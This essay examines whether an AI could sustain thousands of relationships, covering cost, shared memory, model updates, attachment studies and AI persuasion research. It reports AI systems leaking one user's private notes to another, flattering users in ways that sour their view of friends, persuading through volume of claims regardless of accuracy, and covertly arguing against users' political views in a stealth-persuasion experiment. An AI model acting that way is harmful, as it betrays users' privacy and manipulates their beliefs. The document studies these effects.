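Suppose an AI deals with 10,000 people and sends each of them 20 replies a day. That is 200,000 replies a day, or about 2.3 a second. If each reply takes ten seconds to produce, an average of 23 instances are working at any moment, and perhaps a hundred or more at busy times. The AI doesn't need 10,000 copies running permanently, because after an instance reads the notes on one person and writes a reply, the same computer can serve someone else.

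If the model reads 10,000 tokens of instructions, notes and recent messages for each reply and writes 100, it reads 2 billion tokens a day and writes 20 million. The table shows what this would cost with a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, and with two newer ones, GPT-6.2 Sol and OpenAI's most capable public model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Luna's prices come from OpenAI's price list, Sol's from the page that gives its context window, and Astra's from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

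| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Reading, per day | Writing, per day | Total per day | Per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $200 | $10 | $210 | 2 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $4,000 | $200 | $4,200 | 42 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16,000 | $800 | $16,800 | $1.68 |

Reading accounts for about 95 per cent of the bill in every case, so the operator is mostly paying for the model to process background on each person. Providers give a large discount on text that a model has recently processed, which cuts Sol's price from $2 to $0.10 per million tokens. If nine-tenths of the reading qualified, Sol would cost about $800 a day. That share would be hard to achieve with people who write once an hour, because providers don't keep the processed text for long.

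Providers also charge for a model's reasoning as part of the reply, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each message would add $2,000 a day with Sol. Reviewing 10,000 tokens per person each night to keep the notes up to date would add only about $200.

Prices are also falling. In September, Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Luna and the first version of Sol cost at most half as much as their predecessors. Astra's price fell by a fifth between September and November.

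A human staff would cost far more. A person writing one reply a minute would write 480 in eight hours, so matching this load would take about 417 people working every day. For voice conversations, OpenAI charges 5 cents a minute, plus the cost of any other model used behind them. At the 5-cent rate alone, calling 100,000 people for ten minutes each month would cost $600,000 a year. Those calls would keep 133 employees busy, so the cost is about $4,500 for each employee.

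Commercial assistants already work on a much larger scale. By December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg. OpenAI refers to applying memory to "hundreds of millions of users" but doesn't say how many have it switched on. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, users can turn memory off, and free users at first got only a lightweight, short-term version. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would extend dreaming to free users, after cutting the computing power it requires to about a fifth.

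Hundreds of millions of users is more than a million times Dunbar's number. That figure includes everyone the system can keep notes on. The number of relationships is certainly lower, because many users may only want an occasional recipe or spreadsheet formula.

### Are the copies one party?

Maria may feel that she has been talking to one assistant all month, but different instances probably produced the replies. They share the model and her notes, which is enough to give the conversation a continuous history. But whether all 10,000 conversations are with a single party depends on whether what one instance learns or promises affects what the others do.

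If the operator keeps each person's notes separate, the AI can't combine what different people tell it. Its instances are like 10,000 clerks with identical training who never speak to one another. Other users can't learn Maria's secrets through the notes about her, but no instance can find out that three of her colleagues have the same complaint about their manager.

If every instance can search everyone's notes, a single instance can find those colleagues, but it still can't consider everybody at once. A 100-token profile for each of 10,000 people would take a million tokens, nearly the whole context window, without covering any of the roughly 50 million pairs among them. An instance would therefore see only what its search returned. Even so, an AI system can save every word it hears from customers and search it in seconds, whereas a company's employees write down only part of what they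 hear.

An assistant that keeps shared notes can reveal one user's information to another. For example, if Maria's colleague Tom asks the same assistant who in the office could travel on 25 June, the search might return the line about Maria's mother. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes research that traced this kind of disclosure to software that searches all users' notes together. In experiments with invented users, researchers could block it by giving each person a separate store, filtering the notes by owner, or checking who owned the search results.

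Those fixes are less useful when an operator wants users to benefit from one another's experience. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that learns which methods suit one scientist's crystallography experiments and saves them in a guide shared by the research group. When a colleague asks what the group is doing, the agent summarises the guide and reveals the scientist's unpublished work. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents a system that shares reusable lessons among users but keeps their personal preferences separate. That would not have protected the scientist, because the reusable lesson was confidential.

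People also disagree about what is private, and *Who Remembers What?* (2026) builds this into a test. Each invented user has nine pieces of identifying information that are always private, plus other facts that are private for some users and not for others, depending on how real people answered a survey. A system therefore can't pass by following one fixed list of forbidden topics. The researchers leave this information in files with neutral names, such as a half-finished loan application, where an agent may come across it during other work, and then check whether any of it has reached another user's notes.

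A model can make conflicting promises even when shared memory lets each instance check what the others have agreed to. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, used a GPT-5.6 model to simulate an agent replying to several meeting invitations at once. In every case, the agent had already promised one time and had another free. Even with all its earlier replies in view, it offered the promised time in 60 to 69 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave it a short list of its promises instead, this fell to 28 per cent at 20 invitations. Forgetting can't explain these errors, though ordinary scheduling would go wrong less often because not every request involves a possible conflict.

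Forgetting caused most of the problems when the agent organised meetings itself. When it was arranging 20 meetings at once with a memory that dropped the oldest messages first, 97 per cent of its proposals repeated times that people had already rejected. Letting the model choose which conversations to keep reduced this to 58 per cent, and keeping everything reduced it to about 11 per cent. Keeping everything also took 10.5 times as many tokens as reading only the relevant conversation. The limited memories held at most 1,500 tokens, so a commercial assistant would not necessarily fail at 20 negotiations, but the experiment shows what happens once a memory of any size is full.

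Parallel copies can also make conflicting promises because of bad timing. Two instances may read the list of promises at the same moment, both find Thursday free, and promise it to different people. Booking software for flights and theatres avoids this by locking a seat while one customer pays for it, and an AI system could lock dates in the same way. But it is much harder to write software that detects when a promise to back Maria for a committee conflicts with encouraging words to Tom about the same post.

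Promise theory, an account of how independent agents cooperate, offers one way to decide who is bound by a promise. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) starts from the rule that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. If each instance is a separate agent, the one that promises to help Maria next Friday can't commit the instance that will answer her then. But Burgess also allows one agent to contain others, so the whole system could make the promise, as a company does when an employee signs a contract. For Maria to rely on that promise, the system needs a reliable way to make later instances keep it.

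### What an update changes

A long relationship with an AI is likely to outlast the model it began with. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 two months later. It also introduced a new voice model and new voices on 15 October, according to its *ChatGPT Release Notes*. Someone who used ChatGPT every day that autumn could have talked to several models without choosing to.

Maria's notes survive such a change because the software stores them outside the model. But her assistant's tone and sense of humour came partly from the old model, and the notes may not describe them. A new model can also respond differently to the same note. For example, "Likes blunt feedback" might lead one model to be frank and another to be rude. This helps explain why some users of AI companions felt they were talking to a different entity after an update, even though the product kept its memory.

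The memory can also change while the model stays the same. If an operator changes how it summarises old conversations, the new summary may include a detail that the old one missed, or leave out one that Maria cared about. Promises are especially easy to lose this way. If the summary shortens "I'll check your cover letter every Friday until you find a job" to "is looking for a job", the promise is lost, although nobody decided to break it.

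An update also affects every relationship at about the same time. An operator with 10,000 users could accidentally make its AI colder towards all of them overnight, whereas a person with 150 friends may fall out with one but won't turn cold towards all 150 at once. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the old model available for a while, or by running the new one on past conversations and comparing the replies before switching. It can also use an update to improve all 10,000 relationships at once, which no human organisation can do by retraining its staff.

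### A "Dunbar's number" for groups of AI agents

Copies that share no notes could still act as one party if they tended to fall into line with one another. The experiment by De Marzo and colleagues, in which AI agents repeatedly chose between two arbitrary options, measured that tendency. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, which is +1 if everyone has chosen the first option, −1 if everyone has chosen the second, and 0.2 if 50 agents are split 30 to 20. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to:

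P(m) = ½ × [tanh(βm) + 1]

The number β is the *majority force*. If it is 0, the agent in effect tosses a coin. An agent faced with a 30–20 split joins the majority about 60 per cent of the time if β is 1, and about 77 per cent if β is 3.

A larger group needs a stronger majority force (β), because a few stray choices are enough to prevent full agreement. According to the researchers' analysis, a group agrees within a reasonable time only if β is above about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β fell as the group grew. The critical size is the group size at which β drops below this threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o, 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo and more than 1,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

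De Marzo and colleagues call these figures the models' own "Dunbar's number" and report that critical size tends to rise with capability. The pattern is loose. The GPT-4o version they tested came out a month after the GPT-4 Turbo version but had less than a tenth of its critical size. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current models.

Agreeing on an arbitrary option is also very different from keeping up a relationship. British drivers, for example, all keep to the left without knowing one another. The agents had no memory, shared history or obligations to one another, and each saw the others only as random names with a letter beside them. A model that fails to reach agreement in a group of 30 could still run a service that stores 10,000 people's birthdays.

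Agents may also need to divide up a task, and they did this less well in a study from April 2026. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026), groups of 2 to 17 players submitted numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Players couldn't communicate or see one another's numbers. After each round they learned whether the total was too high or too low, and in half the games by how much. Suppose ten players are 50 short. If each adds 5, they hit the target, but if each adds 50, they overshoot by 450.

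Both humans and language models did worse in larger groups. In the games with exact feedback, human groups of two or three took an average of 4.3 rounds, and groups of 10 to 17 took 11.1, counting unsolved games as the maximum of 15. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, one of the better models, went from 5.0 to 12.0. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", several models beat humans in small groups.

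The models did play differently from people. On average, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error after each round, while groups of models corrected about 139 per cent and so tended to swing back and forth around the target. In games with exact feedback, 19 per cent of players in the largest human groups kept the same number throughout, which left fewer people to coordinate. No model did this. Human groups also improved from one game to the next, but most groups of models did not. Maini and colleagues showed that further training could make a small model change its number less often. The models in the main comparison, which also included Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, are well behind current ones.

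The two studies' results are consistent because the tasks differed. De Marzo and colleagues' agents could see every choice and only had to copy the majority, while those in the number game had to divide a correction among themselves without knowing what the others were doing. An AI with thousands of relationships needs its copies both to agree and to divide up work. Maria and Tom should get the same answer to the same question, but only one of them should be promised the last free place. An operator can give every copy the same instructions and assign each task to just one of them, as a taxi dispatcher does with drivers, so the copies don't have to guess what the others are doing.

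## Do people form relationships with an AI that is also talking to thousands of others?

An AI may be able to keep up 10,000 relationships, but each person in them has limited time and closeness to give. Researchers who modelled digital avatars estimated that a relationship in the outermost layer takes 8.81 hours a year. Chatting with an AI for ten minutes a day takes about 61 hours a year, as much as about seven of those relationships. The AI could therefore take a place that a person would otherwise have had, or it could be an addition if the time would have gone on television. Some people may also use it every day without considering it a relationship.

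### How many people use AI for company

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. It found that 33 per cent had used AI as a companion and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, about four in five companion users would still have such a friendship.

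Opinions of these companions varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians who had AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 per cent in Poland. In most countries, young people were more likely to give a medium rating than a high or a low one.

The figures for adults are similar. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Most had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a product designed for companionship. In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 27 per cent of adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models.

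Using an AI for company once in a year hardly amounts to a relationship. In the British survey, 8 per cent used one for company weekly and 4 per cent daily. If frequency of contact alone defined the support clique, roughly one British adult in ten would have an AI in theirs, which is hard to believe.

What people will tell an AI may be a better guide to closeness. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. Over a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026). But nearly everyone has a relative they would rather not confide in, so this result doesn't show that they were close to the AI.

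### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

Surveys can't separate the effects of using an AI from the traits of the people who seek one out, so Kirk and colleagues ran an experiment with the adults they had surveyed. They altered the replies of a model, Llama 3.1 70B, with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity as it runs. Adding the vector made the model seek a relationship with the user by joking, expressing emotion, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers chose this method partly because users can talk a model out of written instructions about its manner, whereas the vector kept working in tests where the model was asked to change its manner.

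Each participant talked to one of five versions of the AI, from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics, with an AI that either could or couldn't remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

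In the first session, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because the warm versions had become less engaging and the cold ones more so. Meanwhile, participants grew more attached to the AI, as measured by how much they agreed each week that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. These ratings rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions, even though people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed.

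Kirk and colleagues compare this with mild forms of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. About 23 per cent of participants followed that pattern, while 45 per cent came to like the AI more and miss it more. Compared with a cold AI, a warm one led to one extra case of wanting it more while liking it less for every 23 people. The effect is real but modest, and most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some may have been sorry that a paid study was ending, since nearly all said they had enjoyed it.

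Engagement and attachment both peaked at moderate warmth, when the researchers added the vector at half strength. The warmest version put people off, perhaps because it seemed false coming from a machine. The typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama with the vector at 0.28 of full strength, so ordinary assistants were already close to the level that produced the most attachment.

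At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time and earned no extra pay, but 44 per cent of participants said goodbye anyway. They had reported more sadness about parting than those who left at once, at 66 points compared with 36.

Some of these goodbyes were probably just good manners. The odds of saying goodbye were about half as high after a single session as after a month, which would mean that roughly 28 per cent of people did so then. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two groups. Users of the coldest version also said goodbye fairly often, so warm and cold versions did not differ clearly overall. The share of people who had become attached is therefore probably well below 44 per cent.

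Still, an AI seems able to start a bond in a small fraction of the time a person needs. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes, whereas Hall estimated that two people need 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends. But feeling sad when a conversation ends takes less attachment than friendship does, and the average participant still saw the AI as more of a tool than a friend.

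### Memory made less difference than warmth

If people feel they have a relationship with an AI because it remembers them, the participants whose AI had a memory should have become much more attached. Another model summarised each of their conversations, including their preferences and feelings, the advice they received and anything the AI told them about itself. Their AI had access to these summaries in later sessions.

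Participants noticed the memory. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, those whose AI had the memory gave an average of 83.6 out of 100, and those whose AI lacked it gave 33.0. Yet the memory had little or no effect on most outcomes. The table compares its effects with those of warmth, in points on 100-point scales.

| Participants' rating of the AI | Warm compared with cold | Memory compared with none |
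|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | no clear effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | no clear effect |
| Helpful | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| Seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Among people whose AI had no record of them, those with a warm version were 13 percentage points more likely to think it remembered them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found something similar in the United States in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Over three weeks, participants came to feel slightly more understood by a flattering or neutral AI, although the researchers wiped its chat history after every conversation.

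This counts somewhat against the idea that persistent memory is what would let an AI keep thousands of relationships. In the early weeks, most of users' attachment might come from the AI's pleasant manner, which adds almost nothing to the operator's cost per user.

But a month of short conversations gives an AI little to remember. Participants in the British study also picked from a menu of 25 topics, so they could discuss something new each day and rarely need the AI to recall the last conversation. Forgetting matters more in a long relationship. It is a small lapse for a friend to forget what you said about your job on Tuesday, but much worse if, after a year, they have to ask again whether your mother is alive. Memory also lets an AI follow up on promises, which neither study tested. The result is therefore good evidence that people can become attached to an AI that doesn't remember them,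 but whether they would stay attached is less certain because the evidence for that is weak.

### Is it attachment?

Researchers disagree about whether to call these bonds attachment, a term psychologists first used for the tie between a young child and a caregiver. *Human-AI attachment* explains that, in the classic account, an attachment figure is both a *safe haven*, which comforts someone in distress, and a *secure base*, which gives them the confidence to explore. On a strict definition, a person is attached to an AI if they turn to it when upset, suffer when separated from it and reliably find comfort or safety in it.

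Some scholars complain that studies of AI have used the word "attachment" too loosely and should keep to this definition. Others think some users are already attached in this sense, and point to Replika, which is available whenever someone wants comfort. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* also presents attachment research as a way to explain the emotional bonds that chatbots create.

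The evidence from Kirk and colleagues is incomplete by the strict standard. They measured distress at separation directly and asked participants whether they wished they could talk to the AI between sessions. But they had scheduled the conversations, so they couldn't observe whether people went to the AI when upset. They also didn't test whether having the AI made anyone bolder in the rest of their life.

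The term "attachment" can apply even though an AI doesn't need its user in return, just as a toddler is attached to a parent without having to look after them. Someone could therefore be strongly attached to an AI that wouldn't count among Dunbar's 150, which covers relationships with mutual obligations.

The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* observes that a user who switches to a technically comparable assistant may not feel it is the same companion. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that trouble adapting to the loss of a particular AI relationship might predict lasting distress better than general dependence on AI does. Even untested, the distinction is useful because people can depend on an AI and still accept a replacement. Someone who panics when ChatGPT goes down an hour before a deadline, for example, would finish the work with a competitor's product.

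Questionnaires often blur the difference between emotional dependence on an AI and reliance on it as a useful tool. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that researchers may confuse the two when they write their own measures of AI dependence around symptoms of addiction, such as craving and withdrawal. A newer 15-question scale, which its developers tested in five studies with 1,259 people, separates emotional closeness to an AI from *social substitution*, or using it in place of human contact. A person can score high on closeness and low on substitution, so a strong bond with an AI doesn't by itself mean that it has replaced a human friend.

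### Does the AI take someone's place?

Experiments lasting a few weeks have found little sign that companion chatbots affect people's social lives. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. Replika users felt more need for company and support after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

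Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it had helped their relationships with family and friends more. Their scores on a separate scale of social health did not show the same pattern, so they may have been describing how they felt about the chatbot rather than a change in their friendships. A sample of this size could also miss small effects.

Most people gave up the chatbot once the study stopped paying them to use it. Four weeks later, only 22 per cent of those who answered a follow-up survey had kept using Replika, while 62 per cent of the other group had kept playing the word games. This contrasts with the British study, in which a warm AI made people say they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, though it is easier to say this than to keep using a chatbot. However, people who choose to download Replika probably want a companion more than people assigned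 to use it.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe two exploratory studies that had different results. Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to have personal conversations with a chatbot for five weeks. Participants grew more attached to the chatbot, and also came to like spending time with other people more. Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less, and those who chatted longest tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. This study had no comparison group without the chatbot, so something else, such as the time of year, could have caused the overall changes.

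An AI might also change what people think of their friends without reducing the time they spend with them. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 American adults and analysed results from 1,364. They randomly assigned participants to a flattering AI that took the user's side, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned the user's views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, because flattery can do most harm there.

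People with the flattering AI spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one, but were less satisfied with that time (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also came to feel almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41 per cent of the difference in satisfaction. Friends may seem worse in comparison with an AI that always agrees.

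The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned it only as an exploratory measure. It also compares two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether talking to AI at all makes people less satisfied with their friends. But a related experiment suggests how displacement could begin. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had talked to the flattering AI were more likely than those who had talked to the neutral one to feel they had discussed the problem enough. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand. If that happened often, people might see their friends as much as before but confide in them less and become less close.

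Longer studies give less reason to think AI makes up for missing friends. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Talking to chatbots did not make them less lonely, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). The scoping review cites an analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions, which would fit a cycle where lonely people turn to AI and then become lonelier. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers studied more than 1,000 Character.AI users and found poor well-being among those who had few human contacts and used it to make virtual friends.

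These findings don't establish cause and effect. Gallup also found that people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but its researchers cautioned that loneliness might have led people to AI, or that something else might explain both. For example, someone whose only close friend has moved abroad may start talking to a chatbot and stay lonely for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

If people have a fixed capacity for relationships, as Tamarit and colleagues assume, an AI may use less of it than a friend does, because you don't have to remember its birthday or help it move house. Talking to it does take time, but that time may come from something other than friendship. In the Gallup survey, 72 per cent of young people said they spent time online scrolling through short posts and videos, and six in ten often or always scrolled when they were lonely. If an AI replaced some of that scrolling,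 people wouldn't have to give up a friend to make time for it.

Time still limits how many such ties one person could have. Fifty AI companions at ten minutes a day each would take more than eight hours, so companies that offer them are competing for the same limited time in each user's day.

### Does it matter that everyone else has it too?

A person who gives attention to one friend usually has less for others. An AI's conversations with other users take nothing away from yours unless they slow the service down, so one ordinary reason for jealousy doesn't apply.

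However, scarcity also makes a friend's attention flattering. If you are one of someone's five closest friends, they chose you over nearly everyone else they know. An AI that is equally warm to 10,000 users hasn't chosen any of them over the others. Farley's correspondents checked the colour of his ink because they wanted some sign that he had written to them in particular.

The evidence is indirect. Kirk and colleagues varied the AI's warmth, memory and subject of conversation, and Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much it agreed with the user, but neither study compared people who had been reminded of the AI's other users with people who hadn't. The participants had all agreed to take part in a study, so they had good reason to suppose that others were talking to the same system, and some became attached anyway. In the British study, participants also rated their comfort with telling the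 AI personal things at 68 out of 100 on average. So people don't have to believe that an AI talks only to them to become attached to it, though their attachment might be stronger if they did.

Knowing that an AI has other users is different from seeing evidence of them. Broadcasters' fans know that millions of others are listening, yet still feel a bond with the broadcaster. An AI companion's other users are even less visible, because each person sees only their own conversation. The replies refer to that person's life, and on some services the user has designed the character. Someone who says "my Replika" may think of it as a separate individual, with a history that no other user shares. That illusion would be harder to keep up if two friends found that they had received the same tender message.

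Sharing an AI probably matters most when its users want incompatible things. For example, Maria may not mind that her assistant also helps thousands of strangers with their cover letters. But if she tells it what worries her about a job interview, and later learns that it went on to coach Tom for the same job, she has a reason to tell it less next time, however warm it is.

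## Do many shallow relationships produce real influence?

An AI with 10,000 relationships has influence only if it leads people to believe or do things they otherwise wouldn't. How likely that is depends on how much they would have to give up to comply with a request. The table shows four kinds of influence the operator of Maria's assistant might try to have on her.

| Kind of influence | Example | What it costs Maria |
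|---|---|---|
| Passing on information | She hears about a vacancy and tells a friend | almost nothing |
| Changing an opinion | She comes to favour a new tram line | some thought |
| A small favour | She signs a petition for the tram | a few minutes |
| Costly support under pressure | She speaks up for the tram after her employer warns her not to | perhaps her job |

Almost anyone can tell Maria about a vacancy, but very few people could get her to risk her job.

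### News from acquaintances

The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that acquaintances are often more useful than close friends for finding work. Close friends tend to know the same people you do, so they hear about the same vacancies. Acquaintances share fewer of your contacts and may have information you couldn't otherwise get, according to an MIT News report on a large test of the idea.

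The idea needed testing because some later studies had found that strong ties were more useful for getting jobs. Those studies looked at the networks people already had, which can mislead. For example, job seekers make more contacts than other people, and close friends often work in the same trade. LinkedIn's experiments on the feature that suggests new contacts avoided this problem by randomly giving some users more suggestions of weak ties and others more of strong ones. Scientific American's *A Massive LinkedIn Study Reveals Who Actually Helps You Get That Job* describes how a team led by Karthik Rajkumar and Guillaume Saint-Jacques used five years of this data to separate the effect of a tie's strength from the effect of having more ties.

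Weak ties helped people find jobs more than strong ones did, but the weakest were not always the best. When the researchers measured strength by shared contacts, a new tie helped most if the two people had about ten contacts in common, and less if they had more. When they measured it by how often people messaged each other, the ties with the fewest messages helped most. The researchers counted a job as coming through a tie if someone joined a company where the contact had started at least a year earlier. Such moves became more common when people gained weak ties, but that doesn't show that the contact mentioned the vacancy.

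An AI that talks to 10,000 people in different towns and workplaces is well placed to pass on news. If it can use what one person says to help another, it could tell Maria about a job that a stranger mentioned. Hardly anyone connects so many separate social circles, and the AI's operator would have some power over who hears what. But the AI has this advantage only with information that people can't easily find elsewhere. Maria can find an advertised job with a search engine, and if the job is unadvertised, the AI may know about it only because someone mentioned it in confidence.

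### Votes from close friends

Voting takes more effort than listening to a tip, and close friends seem to matter much more for it. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on American Facebook users on the day of the 2010 congressional elections. About 60 million people saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a button for telling others they had voted and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the message without the pictures, and 613,000 saw no message. The researchers then checked the public voting records of 6.3 million of these users to see whether they had voted.

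The message raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points when it showed friends' faces. Without the faces, it had no measurable effect, even though it came from a site these people used regularly.

The researchers also looked for effects on the friends of people who saw the message. Users had 149 Facebook friends on average, about 10 of whom counted as close because they and the user interacted often on the site. For each close friend who saw the message with faces, a user became 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. The other 139 friends had no detectable effect on voting, although they made users slightly more likely to click the "I Voted" button. Bond and colleagues estimate that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 282,000 through close friends, although close friendships made up only 7 per cent of friendships on the site.

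Some of this influence probably happened away from Facebook. Close friends are more likely to meet in person, where someone who had seen the message may have brought up the election. The effect per close friend was only a little larger than random variation could produce. But a repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election again found more voting among the close friends of people who got the message, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke.

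The experiment detected no effect from ordinary friends, but it could have missed a small one. The researchers had voting records for only about a tenth of users, so an effect of 0.016 points per friend would probably have escaped notice. If each of a user's 139 ordinary friends had that effect, together they would match the influence of ten close friends at 0.224 points each, or about 2.2 points. The experiment therefore shows that it takes many acquaintances to match one close friend's influence, but it can't rule out that enough of them would have a combined effect.

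### Changing an opinion

AI models can change a stranger's mind about politics in one conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in Science, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A typical persuasive conversation moved them about 9 points towards the model's side, compared with people who had no such conversation. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more effective than a 200-word written message, which suggests that an AI could change more minds by talking to people one at a time than by broadcasting to them.

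If persuasion depended on knowing someone well, personalisation should have helped a great deal. The researchers tried three methods:

- They told the model what the person thought at the start and why.
- They trained models on earlier conversations, along with details about each participant such as age and political party.
- They used a second model, which also had these details, to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person.

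Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could.

So an operator may not need detailed notes on 10,000 people to change their opinions, just as people can become attached to an AI that doesn't remember them. But knowing someone's age, party and opinions is not the same as having a relationship with them. The models had no shared history with the participants, so the study can't show whether a companion of two years would be more convincing than a stranger. Memory might also increase influence indirectly. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked chatbots for advice every day for five days. Personalisation affected how they sought advice and shared information, which could change how many chances an AI gets to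 influence them.

AI models are also more persuasive than people who are practised at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

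This advantage came mainly from writing more, and faster. The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate. None of this requires a bond with the listener. But the human persuaders were all strangers too, and the researchers caution that AI may not have the same lead over someone the listener already knows and trusts.

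Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained after a month. For the comparison with human experts, the researchers followed up with 2,782 participants 5 to 10 months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks. That doesn't conflict with the longer studies, because two weeks is too short to show most of the decline.

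### Eight weeks with a familiar chatbot

The participants in these studies had all agreed to a conversation on a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to an ongoing relationship. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

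Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers calculated that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hints would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which is too small to distinguish from no effect, and the open conversation by 21 points.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people who were meant to receive hints had got any. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40 per cent had still never had a conversation that mentioned a basic income. Elections may come up even less often. Velez and colleagues cite figures showing that in late September 2026 only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, concerned elections or voting.

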